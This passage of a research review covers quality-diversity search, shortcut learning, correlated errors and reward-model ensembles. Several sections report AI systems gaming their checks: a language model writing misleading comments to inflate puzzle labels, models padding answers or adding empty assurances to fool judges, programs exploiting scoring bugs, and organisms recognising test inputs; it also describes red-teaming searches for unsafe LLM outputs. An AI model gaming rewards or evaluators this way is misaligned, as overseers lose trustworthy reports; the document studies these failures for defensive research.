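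But a high QD-score doesn't guarantee that any solution is good enough. Ten elites with a quality of 0.5 add up to 5, while four perfect ones add up to 4. If only a perfect score solves the task, the archive with the higher QD-score contains no solution. In *Overcoming Deceptive Rewards with Quality-Diversity*, Feiden and Garcke (2023) found a similar mismatch when they ran several algorithms on 100 generated mazes with six random seeds. MAP-Elites solved 86.8% of the mazes whether its descriptor was the robot's last position or its direction of travel. Yet the last-position version had the lowest QD-score of all the archive-based methods they compared, while the direction version had the highest of the MAP-Elites versions. Describing robots by direction lets many of them crowd near the goal, which raises the total without solving more mazes.

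The same experiment is good evidence that these archives help with deception. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm, Soft Actor-Critic, solved 16.3% of the mazes with the same number of simulated steps.

### Choosing the behavior descriptor

Pugh and colleagues classify descriptors by how closely they *align* with quality. In a maze, a robot's final position is highly aligned, since reaching every position includes reaching the goal. The direction it faces is not, because a robot can face every combination of directions without getting anywhere. On two harder mazes, every algorithm that searched for diversity in direction alone was worse at finding solutions than ordinary selection by fitness. The algorithms that used final position were better than ordinary selection, whether or not they also used direction.

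This is a problem because users often want variety in something unrelated to quality, such as the number of legs on a walking robot. Pugh and colleagues suggest searching with two descriptors at once, an aligned one to get past the traps and another for the variety the user wants. One such combination was among the best methods by QD-score on all three mazes.

Bahlous-Boldi, Faldor and colleagues (2025) point out in *Dominated Novelty Search* that the user has to set a grid's bounds in advance and that many cells may be unreachable. The number of cells also grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. If the descriptor is a robot's position at 30 moments, the grid has 60 dimensions, and even dividing each dimension in two would give about 10¹⁸ cells.

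Their method uses no grid and favors solutions that outperform their neighbors or behave differently from better-performing solutions. They also show that MAP-Elites is equivalent to an ordinary evolutionary algorithm in which the best solution in each cell keeps its fitness score and every other solution's score is set to minus infinity. On this view, local competition is the essential part of quality-diversity search, and the archive is one way to organize it.

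Feiden and Garcke also tried an archive without a grid. When the archive is full, the method compares the two solutions with the most similar behavior and removes the worse one. With occasional "extinctions" that shrink the archive from 72 solutions to 20, this method solved up to 94.2% of their mazes.

### Gradients for large networks

Random mutation works well for networks with few parameters. In a network with 100,000, almost any random change is useless or harmful, so later variants of MAP-Elites work out which way to change the parameters.

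Colas, Huizinga and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling MAP-Elites to Deep Neuroevolution*, estimate this direction by trial. They make n slightly altered copies of an elite with parameters θ, score each one with a function F, and combine the changes in proportion to the scores:

estimated gradient = (1 / nσ) × Σ F(θ + σε_i) × ε_i

Here ε_i is a random direction and σ is the size of the step. For example, with one parameter, a step of 0.1 and two copies, the copy that steps up might score 5.3 and the copy that steps down 5.1. The estimate is (5.3 − 5.1) / (2 × 0.1) = 1, so the parameter should increase. The researchers use 10,000 copies for each update. F can measure either performance or novelty, and their full method alternates between the two.

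They tested the method on a simulated four-legged robot, with a grid based on how often each foot touched the ground. After building the archives, they disabled some of the robot's joints and searched each archive for a gait that still worked. The archives built with performance gradients contained gaits that let the damaged robot walk in every case tested. MAP-Elites with random mutation had filled far more cells, but its best gaits left the robot standing still, so high coverage was a poor guide to whether an archive was useful.

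*Diversity Policy Gradient for Sample Efficient Quality-Diversity Optimization* (Pierrot, Flajolet and colleagues, 2022) introduces QD-PG, which updates networks using gradients from reinforcement learning. These gradients draw on every time step of a run, not only its final score. QD-PG updates half of the selected networks to earn more reward and the other half to visit states far from those already in an archive. In a deceptive maze for a four-legged robot, the best robot stopped about 1 unit from the goal on average. With only one kind of update, it stopped 59 units away. Training on the sum of the two rewards left it 33 units away, perhaps because the two gradients often point in opposite directions and cancel out.

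QD-PG also needed far fewer simulated steps than the method of Colas and colleagues. But QD-PG requires a description of each moment that matches the descriptor of the whole run. Position works for both in a maze, but Pierrot and colleagues found such a description hard to design for ordinary walking tasks.

### How this differs from disagreement training

Most disagreement methods compare models' predictions on inputs the developer supplies, and the developer doesn't have to know how the models will differ. Quality-diversity search compares behavior only on the dimensions in a descriptor, which someone usually chooses beforehand. If the descriptor is a robot's final position, two robots that reach the same spot by different routes count as the same, and MAP-Elites keeps only the better one. Similarly, an archive can separate a shortcut from the intended rule only if the descriptor captures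 the difference between them.

Disagreement training tries to keep every model accurate on the training data, whereas MAP-Elites stores the best solution found in each cell even if it is poor. A user who wants only good candidates therefore has to filter the archive afterwards.

The MAP-Elites grid avoids D-BAT's problem with a third model in two-class tasks, because a solution's cell depends only on its own behavior. Adding solutions elsewhere in the grid does not change what that solution has to do.

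### Does diversity have to be an explicit goal?

Some researchers doubt that a search needs descriptors to get past deception. In *Can the Problem-Solving Benefits of Quality Diversity Be Obtained Without Explicit Diversity Maintenance?*, Boldi and Spector (2023) argue that the usual comparisons are unfair because quality-diversity search gets much more information from its descriptors than the other algorithm, which typically receives only one total score. A fairer comparison would use an algorithm that receives the separate parts of the score.

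Boldi, Ding and Spector (2023) tested such a rival in *Objectives Are All You Need*. In one task, the knight's tour, a chess knight must visit all 64 squares of the board exactly once. The task is deceptive because a tour that misses one square may look nothing like a complete one. The researchers split the score by region, for example into the number of squares visited in each quarter of the board, and chose parents by *lexicase selection*. To choose each parent, this method puts the partial scores in a new random order, keeps only the solutions that are best on the first score, then keeps the best of those on the second, and so on until one is left.

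Suppose tour A visits 16, 2, 10 and 4 squares in the four quarters, and tour B visits 9 in each. B has the higher total, 36 against 32, so selection by total score always picks B. Lexicase selection picks A whenever the first or third quarter is compared first, which is half the time. Specialists like A therefore survive, which keeps the population varied without any measure of variety.

With 16 or 64 partial scores, lexicase selection found longer tours than MAP-Elites. Both methods reached the goal in a deceptive maze, but lexicase selection reached it sooner. It also had a higher QD-score on both tasks, even though MAP-Elites works directly on the cells that make up that score.

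Splitting the score by location might bring the descriptor back in indirectly, since MAP-Elites used final position on both tasks. To check, the researchers split the maze score by time instead, into the reward from each part of the run. Lexicase selection still did well on the deceptive maze, but it explored less in a second version, where the aim was to reach as many places as possible with little energy. The objection is therefore strong when diversity is only a means to one good solution, the use Boldi and Spector had in mind. It is weaker when users want the varied collection itself, because the partial scores then have to reflect the kind of variety they want.

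A later theoretical result supports quality-diversity search but doesn't settle this dispute. In *Quality-Diversity Algorithms Can Provably Be Helpful for Optimization*, Qian, Xue and Wang (2024) studied the problem of choosing at most k items when each extra item adds less value the more one already has, as with sensors that cover overlapping areas. They used the number of chosen items as the descriptor, so the archive keeps the best selection of each size and can build larger selections from good small ones. MAP-Elites then reaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible value in an expected time that grows polynomially with the size of the problem. On some instances, an algorithm with an equally large population that looks only at total value needs exponential time to reach about half. Boldi and Spector consider that kind of single-score algorithm too weak a comparison, and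 the proof does not cover lexicase selection.

Boldi and Spector still work on explicit diversity. Both co-wrote *Dominated Novelty Search*, which drops the grid but relies on behavior descriptors.

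## Whether a quality-diversity archive exposes a shortcut

Lehman and Stanley built novelty search for deceptive objectives, which differ from objectives that allow a shortcut. In their maze, rewarding closeness to the goal misleads the search, but a robot that reaches the goal still gets the highest score. When an objective allows a shortcut, the wrong behavior earns the full reward. For example, on CoinRun levels where the coin is always at the right end, an agent that ignores the coin and runs right scores as well as one that pursues it.

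A developer can tell that a search is caught in a deceptive trap because its score is low. The score doesn't reveal a shortcut, because a search that has found one already has the top score, and further exploration can't raise it. Lexicase selection, which Boldi and colleagues proposed as a rival to MAP-Elites, has the same limit, because splitting the reward into parts doesn't help if the shortcut earns every part in full.

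*How novelty search escapes the deceptive trap of learning to learn* describes an early experiment in evolving agents that can learn. Evolution for fitness tends to settle on fixed habits, because they raise fitness sooner than learning does. Novelty search did significantly better in a T-shaped maze, where learners and non-learners behave differently. The fixed habits resemble shortcuts, but the objective was only deceptive, since agents that learned could eventually score higher. The result still suggests that novelty search can separate two kinds of rule when they lead to different behavior during the search.

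### A thought experiment with a moved coin

In a hypothetical MAP-Elites run on a simplified CoinRun, the agent starts in the middle of each level, and the coin is at the right end of every training level. Quality is the reward on these training levels, and the behavior descriptor is where the agent stops.

An agent that runs right and an agent that seeks the coin both stop at the right end with full reward, so they compete for the same cell. Because they tie, the archive keeps whichever agent arrives first, which will probably be the one that runs right because its rule is easier to find. The finished archive would contain one successful agent and many unsuccessful ones that stop elsewhere, with no sign that a second successful rule exists.

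Adding "got the coin" to the descriptor would not help. On the training levels, every agent that reaches the right end also gets the coin, so the new dimension never separates two successful agents. Even a descriptor that names the right concept can expose a shortcut only if the search also measures it where the shortcut fails.

Now suppose the developer builds one altered level with the coin at the left end, and uses where the agent stops on that level as the descriptor. The developer still measures quality only on the training levels.

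| Agent | Reward on training levels | Stopping place on the altered level |
|---|---|---|
| Runs right | Full | Right end |
| Seeks the coin | Full | Left end |
| Runs right on familiar levels, stands still on others | Full | Middle |

The archive can now keep all three agents because they fall into different cells. The developer did not have to define a reward for the altered level or mention the coin in the descriptor. But the third agent differs from the first for a reason unrelated to coins, so someone still has to look at the elites and choose among them.

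A descriptor can expose a shortcut only if it covers situations where the shortcut and the intended rule lead to different behavior and records that difference. A count of the agent's jumps on the altered level would probably not record it.

Like the target data in disagreement training, the altered levels provide cases where the rules conflict, without needing labels. Disagreement training can work from stored images, whereas an archive requires running the agents in the altered levels. However, the archive doesn't depend on a particular mix rate, because two agents that behave differently on a single altered level can occupy separate cells, however often they agree elsewhere.

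A single level with a randomly placed coin may not be enough to expose the shortcut, because an agent that always moves right often gets the coin by accident. At the 55.5% success rate that Armstrong and colleagues measured, it would get every coin on five independent levels about 5% of the time. But if the descriptor records success or failure on each level, each added level doubles the number of cells, so ten levels give 1,024 cells.

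If the developer can also compute the correct reward on the altered levels, training on those levels is simpler, as Langosco and colleagues and Shah and colleagues suggest. The archive is therefore most useful when the developer can build unfamiliar situations but can't automatically determine what the agent should do in them.

### Robots that recover from damage

The strongest evidence that stored variety helps under new conditions comes from robotics. Cully, Clune and colleagues (2014), in *Robots that can adapt like animals*, used MAP-Elites to prepare a six-legged robot for injuries nobody had specified in advance. The descriptor had six numbers, each giving the share of time one foot touched the ground. Each number could take five values, so the grid had 15,625 cells. A search in simulation filled about 13,000 of them with gaits.

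When the real robot slows down, it chooses a gait from the archive as follows:

1. It tries a gait that the archive predicts will be fast.
2. It measures its actual speed.
3. It updates the predicted speed of that gait and of similar ones.
4. It repeats these steps until a gait reaches more than 90% of the best speed still predicted for any gait.

The table compares the median speed of the gaits chosen in this way with that of a standard hand-designed gait.

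| Condition | Standard gait (m/s) | Gait from the archive (m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 0.24 | 0.32 |
| One leg shortened by half | 0.04 | 0.24 |
| One leg without power | 0.03 | 0.22 |
| One leg missing | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| Two legs missing | 0.05 | 0.17 |

In the four damaged conditions, the robot typically needed about a minute and eight trials. Results were similar when the researchers picked six descriptors at random from 63 possibilities, which suggests that many kinds of variety in walking are useful after damage.

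This success does not carry over directly to shortcuts. Damage changed which gait was fastest, but the researchers still wanted speed and the robot could still measure it, so a few trials were enough to identify a good gait. An agent with a shortcut objective has no such measure of what its designers want unless someone provides the correct reward under the new conditions.

Kumar, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *One Solution is Not All You Need*, pursued a similar aim without an archive. They trained five policies (rules for choosing actions) in one environment and added a bonus for being recognizable:

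bonus = ln q(z | s) − ln p(z)

The policy's number is z, s is the state it visits, q is the probability that a second network assigns to the correct policy after seeing that state, and p is the probability of guessing correctly, which is 1/5. The bonus is ln(0.9 / 0.2), or about 1.5, when q is 0.9, and it falls to zero when q is 0.2, which is no better than guessing. A policy receives the bonus only while its total reward stays close to the best achievable, so it can't get the bonus by failing at the task in a distinctive way.

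The researchers then changed the environment by adding an obstacle, pushing a joint or switching off motors. They ran each policy once and kept the one with the highest reward. In one task, a simulated runner had to reach a goal, and scores closer to zero were better. Policy 5 was best without a push, at −72. Under a moderate push it fell to −424, while policy 1 scored −223. Under a stronger push, policy 3 was best at −284 and policy 1 dropped to −869. Across three simulated robots, the method was at least as robust as ordinary training with one or five policies, although every method failed on most tasks when the changes were large.

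This method can't be expected to solve the coin problem. Kumar and colleagues' theory covers a new environment only if the new environment's best policy would follow the same path in the training environment. A policy that goes around an obstacle meets this condition, because it can take the same detour when the obstacle is absent. A policy that seeks the coin does not, because it runs right in training and left when the coin moves. The bonus doesn't help either, because the coin-seeking policy visits the same states on the training levels as the one that runs right, so the second network can't distinguish them. Kumar and colleagues caution that the policies' robustness is limited by how well the reward matches the intended task.

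### Different outcomes from the same kind of rule

A descriptor that covers several levels can still fail if the search cannot fill its cells. Windsor, O'Shea and Wu (2023), in *Exploring Novel Quality Diversity Methods For Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, tested such a descriptor on a version of the video game Zelda in which the player must find a key and then a door. They assigned each agent to a cell according to which of ten levels it won, so the grid had 1,024 cells, one for each possible combination of wins.

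| Algorithm | Agents evaluated | Cells filled | Most levels won by one agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAP-Elites | 570,000 | 10 | 2 |
| Variant with differential evolution | 871,000 | 2 | 1 |
| Variant that adapts its mutations (CMA-ME) | 350,082 | 7 | 2 |
| Explorer-Follower, the researchers' own variant | 13,000 | 277 | 7 |

Windsor and colleagues found little evidence of better generalization. Under the Explorer-Follower method, 99.8% of the agents evaluated were altered copies of an agent that had already won at least one level, yet most of these copies could not win many other levels. The method also allowed 50,000 steps per level, although a person needs 200 or fewer. The researchers observe that long runs let highly random agents succeed, so a win may mean only that the agent eventually reached the key and the door by chance.

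The researchers blame the descriptor, because an altered copy of an agent that wins level 1 usually has to win some other level to fill a new cell, which requires generalization that the networks lack. They recommend intermediate goals instead, and their results partly support this. When they added cells for agents that found the key without winning, MAP-Elites filled 56 cells after 80,000 evaluations, although no agent won more than one level.

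The study is weak evidence about shortcuts because it used small networks and counted wins on the same ten levels that defined the cells. But it suggests that in the coin example, a descriptor that separates the intended rule from the shortcut may not be enough, because the cell for the intended rule stays empty unless mutation can produce an agent that follows that rule.

Such a cell may also stay empty because the descriptor is unaligned with quality and so does little to help the search escape deceptive local optima. Where an agent stops on the altered level need not be related to its reward on the training levels. Pugh, Soros and Stanley (2016), in *Searching For Quality Diversity When Diversity Is Unaligned With Quality*, recommend using several descriptors at once in such cases. For the coin, one descriptor could record progress through the training levels and another could record behavior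 on the altered level. The first would help the search find competent agents, and the second would separate those that follow different rules.

Archives can also hold many solutions that differ only in their results. In a common test, MAP-Elites collects policies that each bring a robot to a stop at a different place in a maze. Batra, Tjanaka and colleagues (2024) point out in *Quality Diversity for Robot Learning* that these hundreds or thousands of policies do not transfer to a new maze. They replaced the archive with a standard route planner and one policy that walks to any nearby point. Together, these reached 54% of the cells in a large maze, compared with 46% for the best archive, and only the planner had to run again when the maze changed. The archive's policies differed in their routes through one maze rather than in their interpretation of the task.

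Conversely, agents with similar descriptors can follow different rules. In *Generating and Adapting to Diverse Ad-Hoc Cooperation Agents in Hanabi*, Canaan, Gao and colleagues (2020) built an archive of players for Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards but their own. One descriptor was how often a player gives a hint when it can, which, they note, doesn't determine *which* hint it gives. They also built an agent that estimated its partner's cell in the archive during play and chose a strategy to match. The agent could do better than a single general strategy if it had the correct cell, but it couldn't estimate the cell accurately, apparently because the partner's behavior depended on the agent's own. A cell thus describes an agent's behavior under particular conditions, and the same agent may belong in a different cell under others.

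### Gamed scores and gamed descriptors

Diversity does not stop a search from exploiting a flawed score. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 accounts of evolutionary algorithms that surprised their users. In one, simulated soft robots evolved to have only a few cells, which made the simulator calculate their motion in coarser time steps. Parts of their bodies sank into the ground between steps and the simulator pushed them back out, so the robots drifted quickly by vibrating.

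In another account, networks found a true shortcut. Researchers wanted them to learn during their lifetime which objects were food and which were poison, but the best networks had almost no connections and ignored most of their input. Food and poison always alternated, so a network could succeed by treating each object as the opposite of the last. Presenting the objects in random order removed the shortcut.

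These algorithms mostly selected for fitness, but MAP-Elites would not have prevented the problem. An exploit that raises the score for many behaviors can win many cells, which makes the archive look both full and high-scoring. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) describes a similar risk in systems that evolve computer programs, where one program with an inflated score can become the parent of most later ones. The paper's remedy is a separate AI agent that reads the code of each successful program and prevents any it suspects of exploiting the scoring from becoming parents. *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (2026) describes another such system, in which programs had to choose which parts of a language model's working memory to keep within a fixed budget. Two evolved programs were able to keep everything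 because the scoring code did not check the budget.

An archive can sometimes make an exploit easier to notice. While preparing the six-legged robot, Cully's team expected the cell for gaits in which no foot touches the ground to remain empty, but MAP-Elites filled it. A video showed the robot on its back, walking on its elbows. The descriptor recorded foot contact, while the researchers had been thinking of leg contact. They noticed the mismatch because the grid had a cell for a behavior they believed impossible. This is the clearest example in the collection of an archive exposing a mistaken assumption, though it worked only because the team had an expectation about that cell and checked it.

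A model can also game the descriptor itself. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes this happening in ACES, a system that fills an archive with programming puzzles. One language model writes a puzzle, and another labels the skills it requires, which determines its cell. In a test that started with only three puzzles, the first model began adding comments that described its simple, unrelated code as requiring advanced skills. The second model copied those descriptions into its labels. Mislabeled puzzles filled most of the archive, so its high coverage did not reflect real variety. The developers fixed this by showing the second model only the code.

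Training a language model directly for diversity can have a similar result. Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses*, sample several answers to each prompt and convert each answer to a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Their bonus is proportional to

ln det(L + I)

where L contains the similarity of every pair of answers and I is the identity matrix. The determinant is 5 for four identical answers, 9 for two unrelated pairs of identical answers, and 16 for four unrelated answers. The researchers chose it because average distance between pairs can be high when answers form just two clusters. When they trained a model on average distance and asked it to recommend a city to visit, two cities dominated its answers.

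The model gamed even this better measure. On school mathematics problems, the researchers first combined the bonus with a reward for a correct final answer. The model learned to answer correctly and then add random or irrelevant text, which made its responses differ without adding new ways to solve the problem. The researchers then switched to a reward model that scores the quality of the whole response. With this change, first-attempt accuracy was 76.3%, close to the 76.8% from training without the bonus, and the chance that at least one of ten attempts was correct rose from 87.9% to 91.2%. They acknowledge that needing a reward model limits the method on reasoning tasks.

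A descriptor measured on altered levels could fail similarly if agents recognize those levels. In another example from Lehman and colleagues' collection, a researcher tested digital organisms in isolation and removed any mutant that reproduced faster than its parent. The test always used the same inputs, and the organisms evolved to stop reproducing when they received them. Matching the test inputs to normal conditions helped, but some organisms then varied their behavior at random and still passed. An agent might likewise fill a new archive cell by reacting to a level's unfamiliar look instead of following a different rule.

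### Searching for failures instead of solutions

Quality-diversity search comes closest to exposing shortcuts when it looks for situations where a single trained model fails. Each solution in the archive is then a test case. Its quality score measures how badly the model does on it, and its descriptor identifies the kind of case.

In the coin game, such a search would place the coin in many positions and record where a trained agent misses it. An agent that always runs right would get the coin when it is on the agent's path and miss it when it is behind the starting point. A map of these results would suggest the shortcut. The developer would not need a second agent that follows the intended rule, so the search avoids the hardest premises of the argument for diverse populations. However, it needs a way to recognize failure. The game can check whether the agent got the coin, but a person would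 have to label test photographs of birds.

*Testing for Fault Diversity in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) introduced this approach for trained agents. Earlier testing methods maximized the number of failures, regardless of what they revealed. Such a method would score well by finding a hundred failures with the coin in almost the same place, although a developer would learn more from a few failures of different kinds. The paper found that quality-diversity search uncovers more varied failures for the same number of tests. Its goal was not to identify shortcuts, and a varied set of failures doesn't by itself explain what rule the agent follows.

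Researchers also use MAP-Elites to look for varied inputs that make language models give unsafe answers. Wang, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming*, argue that inputs with different wording or overall meaning don't necessarily reveal different kinds of failure. They therefore use the type of harm and the general style of the input as the descriptors that define cells. Their method filled 19% more of the grid than the best earlier methods. Researchers can also use this kind of archive to compare models. *Quality-Diversity Evolution for Discovering Diverse Vulnerabilities in LLM Safety* reports that models from three developers have different weak points.

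These searches rely on an automated judge to recognize failures, and the judge may have weaknesses. Dharna and colleagues describe one project in which the search found inputs that led the judge to label safe answers as unsafe, so the archive filled with inputs that did not elicit unsafe answers. The researchers replaced the score with a judge that compares answers with each other, which was harder to fool.

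### The missing direct test

No published experiment appears to have tested whether novelty search or MAP-Elites finds the intended rule on a standard shortcut benchmark, such as Waterbirds or CoinRun with a moved coin. The case for using these methods against shortcuts therefore rests on results from related tasks and on reasoning like the thought experiment above.

The computation required may be one reason. CoinRun agents take images as input, which requires large networks, and *Repulsive Population Policy Gradients for Behaviorally Diverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that most traditional quality-diversity methods are infeasible for policies of that size. The paper instead trains a small population with a standard reinforcement learning algorithm and changes the reward to favor differences between members. On tasks with image input, the population performed about as well as ordinary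 agents and was substantially more diverse, so a direct test may now be practical.

Such a test could train three populations of equal size on levels with the coin at the right end. The first would use a descriptor measured on those levels, the second would use a descriptor measured on altered levels without reward, and the third would vary only the random seed. Oracle selection on levels with moved coins would show whether any population contains an agent that seeks the coin. If the thought experiment is right, the first population should do little better than the third, and only the second should have a clear advantage.

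## Errors that all members share

A developer who can't tell which candidate follows the intended rule may combine the whole population by averaging the members' scores or taking a vote. This helps with mistakes that only a few members make, but it doesn't help with a *shared error*, a mistake that all members make on the same inputs, and it helps little with a mistake that most of them make. In the DiffDiv experiment on drawn shapes, for example, the most effective penalty moved 11 of 100 models off the shortcut, so a majority vote would still have followed the shortcut.

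### Programs written separately

Software engineers faced this problem with *N-version programming* long before anyone trained networks to disagree. In this method, several programmers write the same program separately, and the system uses the majority answer. If each version fails on one input in a thousand and the failures are independent, two given versions both fail on one input in a million.

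*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program that decides from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor. They were not allowed to discuss the work, and every program had to pass 200 random tests. The researchers then ran all the programs on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a trusted 28th program.

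Each program was very reliable on its own. Six never failed, and even the worst was right on 99% of inputs. If the programs had failed independently at these rates, two or more would have failed together on about 126 of the million inputs. They failed together on 1,255, about ten times as many, and on two inputs eight programs failed at once.

The programmers had misunderstood the same parts of the problem. Four of them compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because of rounding. Three points lie on a line when the angle they form is 0 or 180 degrees, and other programmers checked for only one of the two. About half of all the faults appeared in more than one program, and every shared fault the researchers had analyzed occurred at both universities.

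Knight and Leveson suggest that compilers and tests catch unusual mistakes more easily than common misconceptions, so the faults that remain are more often shared. Disagreement training has a similar effect because every member has to fit the training data, which eliminates most idiosyncratic rules but not a shortcut that matches every label.

The experiment used one small program and mostly inexperienced programmers. Some proponents of N-version programming criticized it, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused them of misrepresenting the work. The original paper concluded only that N-version systems may be less reliable than the theory predicts, though they can still be useful. Butler and Finelli add, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, that experiments cannot establish that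 versions fail independently at the level of reliability life-critical software needs. For instance, showing that two versions fail together on fewer than one input in a billion would take billions of tests.

The method is attracting interest again because language models have made extra versions cheap, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026).

### Effective size

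A short calculation shows how much correlated errors reduce the value of a population. Suppose J members estimate a quantity, and each member's error has an average of zero and a variance of σ². Let ρ be the average correlation between two members' errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. The variance of the members' average error is the sum of J variances and J(J − 1) covariances, divided by J²:

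[Jσ² + J(J − 1)ρσ²] / J² = σ² × [1 + (J − 1)ρ] / J

The average of n independent members would have an error variance of σ²/n. Setting the two equal and solving for n gives the *effective size* of the population:

effective size = J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

| Correlation ρ | 5 members | 50 members | Upper limit (1/ρ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 | 50.0 | none |
| 0.2 | 2.8 | 4.6 | 5.0 |
| 0.4 | 1.9 | 2.4 | 2.5 |
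| 0.6 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.7 |

When the correlation between members' errors is 0.6, five members are equivalent to 1.5 independent ones, and fifty are equivalent to 1.6. Reducing the correlation to 0.4 helps a population of five more than adding any number of members would.

The formula is exact for averages but only a rough guide to majority votes. Suppose inputs come in four equally common kinds, and consider two populations of three members. In the first population, all three members are wrong on one kind of input, and a different single member is wrong on each of the other three kinds. In the second, all three members are right on one kind, and a different pair is wrong on each of the other three. In both populations, each member is wrong on half of the inputs and any two are wrong together on a quarter, so ρ is zero. But the majority is wrong on 25% of inputs in the first population and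 75% in the second.

### Why agreement cannot rule out a shared error

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, analyze groups of judges, which are models that score another model's answers. They divide each judge's error into a part c that all the judges share and a part u that is its own. If these parts are independent of each other, then

- variance of the average error = Var(c) + Var(u) / J
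- expected disagreement = Var(u) × (J − 1) / J

where disagreement is the spread of the scores around their mean, as in Krogh and Vedelsby's decomposition. The shared part does not shrink as J grows, and it does not appear in the disagreement at all.

The paper also proves that no analysis of the scores alone can detect a shared error. For any amount h,

score = quality + error = (quality + h) + (error − h)

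so three scores of 8 could mean a quality of 8 and no error, or a quality of 5 and a shared error of 3. More judges with the same error would leave both explanations open. To decide between them, a developer needs an outside reference, such as a verified answer, or further assumptions about the errors.

If the developer uses a stronger model as the reference, its scores can also be wrong. Random noise in them looks exactly like an error shared by all the judges, because the developer subtracts the same noisy number from every judge's score. Afrin and Shihab suggest using two references whose errors are unrelated. Multiplying a judge's apparent error against one reference by its apparent error against the other makes the noise cancel on average. This worked in simulation, but two suitable references may be hard to find in practice. Two candidate reference models had a rank correlation of 0.42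 on school mathematics problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts, which have no verified answer to use instead.

Shared errors become more harmful when a system searches for high scores. If it generates K answers and keeps the one with the highest average score, that score overstates the answer's quality. Apart from any constant offset, and if extreme errors are rare enough, the expected overstatement is at most

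√(2v × ln K)

where v is the variance of the judges' average error. Adding judges cannot reduce v below Var(c). Even with unlimited judges, the bound for a search through 32 answers is therefore about 2.6 standard deviations of the shared error.

Afrin and Shihab also had five judges score 32 answers to each of 120 mathematics problems. About 37% of the problems had a correct answer available, but choosing the answer with the highest average score yielded a correct one for only 10% of the problems. Averaging all five judges still beat using one judge by a mean of 2.8 percentage points and made the winning scores less inflated. No more elaborate way of combining the scores was clearly better at selecting correct answers. In a separate test, four judges had an effective size of about 1.5.

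### Ensembles of reward models

Developers often train a language model to produce outputs that a *reward model* scores highly. The reward model, usually trained on human preferences, makes mistakes. *Reward hacking* is exploiting these mistakes to get a high score without doing what people want. If several reward models make different mistakes, averaging their scores should make reward hacking harder.

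Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, studied how different the reward models need to be. They pretrained the same network five times with different random seeds, then fine-tuned each copy five times, giving 25 reward models per task and network size. All 25 were about equally accurate on data similar to their training data. But when used to pick the best of 16 outputs, models from different pretraining runs picked different outputs more than half the time on two of the tasks.

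Ensembles that varied the pretraining seed worked better than those that varied only the fine-tuning seed, and both worked better than single reward models. But neither eliminated reward hacking. Language models trained for factual summaries wrote summaries that were too short, those trained for summary quality wrote ones that were too long, and assistants overused formulaic answer formats. The researchers also tried lowering the score when the reward models disagreed, but this does not protect against an output that all of them overrate. Coste and colleagues, who used synthetic preference labels in earlier work, had been more optimistic about ensembles.

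The method of evaluation can also hide shared errors. *UMM-RM* (Fu and Xue, 2026) compared ensembles of four reward models, trained with different seeds, with a single model merged from several specialized parts. The merged model generally led to higher scores from the reference, a larger reward model. But the reference was trained on the same preference data, so it may have rewarded any bias in those data. Eisenstein and colleagues had the same concern about their own reference model, so they added a judge not trained on the preference data.

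Using models from different families does not necessarily prevent reward hacking. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, Rentschler and Roberts (2026) trained a model on school mathematics problems without giving it the correct answers. Its reward was the logarithm of the probability that an evaluator would answer "Yes" when asked whether the solution was correct. When the model evaluated its own solutions, accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%. As training continued, the reward kept rising but accuracy collapsed. The model had learned to fill its solutions with empty assurances that the answer must be correct.

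The researchers then averaged the rewards from the model itself and three frozen models, one each from the Llama, SmolLM and Mistral families. The reward became smoother, but accuracy still collapsed because the model found wording that most of the four evaluators accepted.

A small outside reference helped much more. When the researchers showed the evaluator the correct answer on 10% of the prompts, accuracy remained stable, and with 1% it declined only slightly. The logarithm may help explain why so few answers were enough. The penalty is about 0.1 for a "Yes" probability of 0.9 but 9.2 for a probability of 0.0001, so one detected error outweighs many small gains. The experiment tested only small evaluators on one kind of task with checkable answers.

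Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) analyze ensembles of reward models in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*. They assume that a developer draws n reward models at random from the same source, such as repeated training runs, and optimally trains a language model on their average score. They prove that as n increases, the result approaches that of training on the source's average reward model. The difference shrinks at least as fast as 1/√n, so quadrupling the number of reward models roughly halves the bound on the difference. If the source's average is biased, however, the result converges to that of training on the biased reward.

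The same theory shows how strongly training can amplify a shared bias. A penalty with weight λ keeps the trained model close to the original one. If the ensemble overrates a response by b, optimal training multiplies that response's odds, relative to a correctly rated one, by an extra factor of

e^(b/λ)

For a bias of 1, this factor is 2.7 when λ is 1 and about 55 when λ is 0.25. The paper reports no ensemble experiments, but its result fits the shared failures that Eisenstein and colleagues observed.

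### How much the errors of language models overlap

Many developers now build panels from existing language models, hoping that different companies' models make different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, this happened 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they picked wrong answers at random. On another leaderboard, with 349 models and more answer options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%.

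Random guessing is a weak baseline for judging how often models make the same errors, since some wrong answers are more tempting than others and some answer keys contain mistakes. But the researchers also found that more accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, even after they accounted for whether models came from the same company and, where known, had the same architecture.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* reports the same trend using a measure that adjusts for accuracy:

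similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

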